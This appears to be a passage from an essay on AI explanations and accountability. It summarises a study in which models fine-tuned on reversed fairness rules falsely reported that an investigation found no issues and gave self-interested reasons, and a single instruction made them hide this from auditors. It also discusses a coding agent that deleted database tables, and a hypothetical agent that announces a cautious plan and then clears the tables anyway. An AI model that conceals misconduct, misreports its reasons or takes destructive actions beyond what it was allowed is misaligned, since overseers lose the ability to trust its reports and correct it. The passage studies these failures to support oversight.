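They took three small models and trained one version of each on rules about fairness and cheating, drawn from a dataset based partly on online forums. They trained another version on reversed rules, which a different AI system had written. The models then faced 100 dilemmas about whether to reveal a secret or keep quiet, such as one in which an unqualified person gets a post through favouritism. For each model, two researchers classified 180 of the stated reasons without knowing which version had produced them. These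 are the results for LLaMA, the model for which the paper reports most detail:

| Version of LLaMA | Instructions | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None added | 40% cite safety rules, 40% cite moral principles |
| Trained on reversed rules | None added | 85% cite self-interest |
| Original | To break norms | 85% cite self-interest |
| Trained on reversed rules | To follow norms | 100% cite moral principles |

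In one dilemma, the original model revealed that executives had interfered with an investigation, citing transparency. The version trained on reversed rules reported that the investigation had found no issues, "to maintain confidentiality and avoid reputational damage". The phrase "protect reputation" was typical of the retrained versions of all three models. But the size of the effect varied, as the retrained Qwen still gave mostly moral reasons and Pixtral's reasons were often incoherent.

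Nguyen and colleagues conclude that auditors can trace a model's reasons to its training data and instructions, which is useful for reconstructing the history of human decisions. If the coding agent had defended the deletion by saying that finished tasks matter more than old records, an investigator would have reason to look for that priority in its training or in the developer's standing instructions.

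The evidence for the link to training data has some weaknesses. The reversed rules all came from one AI system, and their accompanying scenarios were more than twice as long as the others, so the models may have learned a style as well as a norm. The paper also introduces keeping the secret as the safety goal but later treats concealing it as the misaligned choice. This inconsistency affects the paper's claims about harm more than its finding that the reasons changed.

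The last row of the table shows that a single instruction was enough to make a model trained on reversed rules cite moral principles every time. An auditor who relied on those stated reasons would have found nothing wrong with the model, and would have had no warning of what it might say or do under other instructions. The models trained on reversed rules also gave especially explicit and consistent accounts of themselves. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a well-argued justification for a harmful act is harder to contest than a muddled one.

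### In time, to the right person, and true

An explanation gives somebody control only if it comes while there is still something to decide. To prevent the deletion, it had to come before the command ran. The logs that the company read in the morning were too late for that, but the engineer could still withdraw the password before the next run. For Herbert, the explanation has to come before the hiring decision. For a self-driving car, the time available may be a fraction of a second, and then only explanations of earlier behaviour can help, by showing whether the car should be on the road.

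An explanation also has to reach someone who has the power to act on it and a real chance to do so. The manager could have refused the overnight run, so an explanation of what the program might do to the tables would have helped him if he had read it. The same explanation would only have worried the customers, who could do nothing about the run. A supervisor who has a stop button but must watch forty agents may not have a real chance to use it.

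The explanation also has to be true of what drives the machine. If the coding agent had announced a cautious plan to copy the tables first and then cleared them anyway, the engineer would have been safer with no explanation, because without one she might have stayed up to watch. The explanation doesn't have to be complete. The warning "This program sometimes deletes data when a repair fails" would have been enough to make her spend the hour on a safer password, even though it contains nothing about how the model works.

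The explanation the company owes its customers gives them no control, because it comes after the harm and they can't change what happened. It still has to be true. If the company wrote to them blaming "a technical fault" and left out the password, it would not have answered them.
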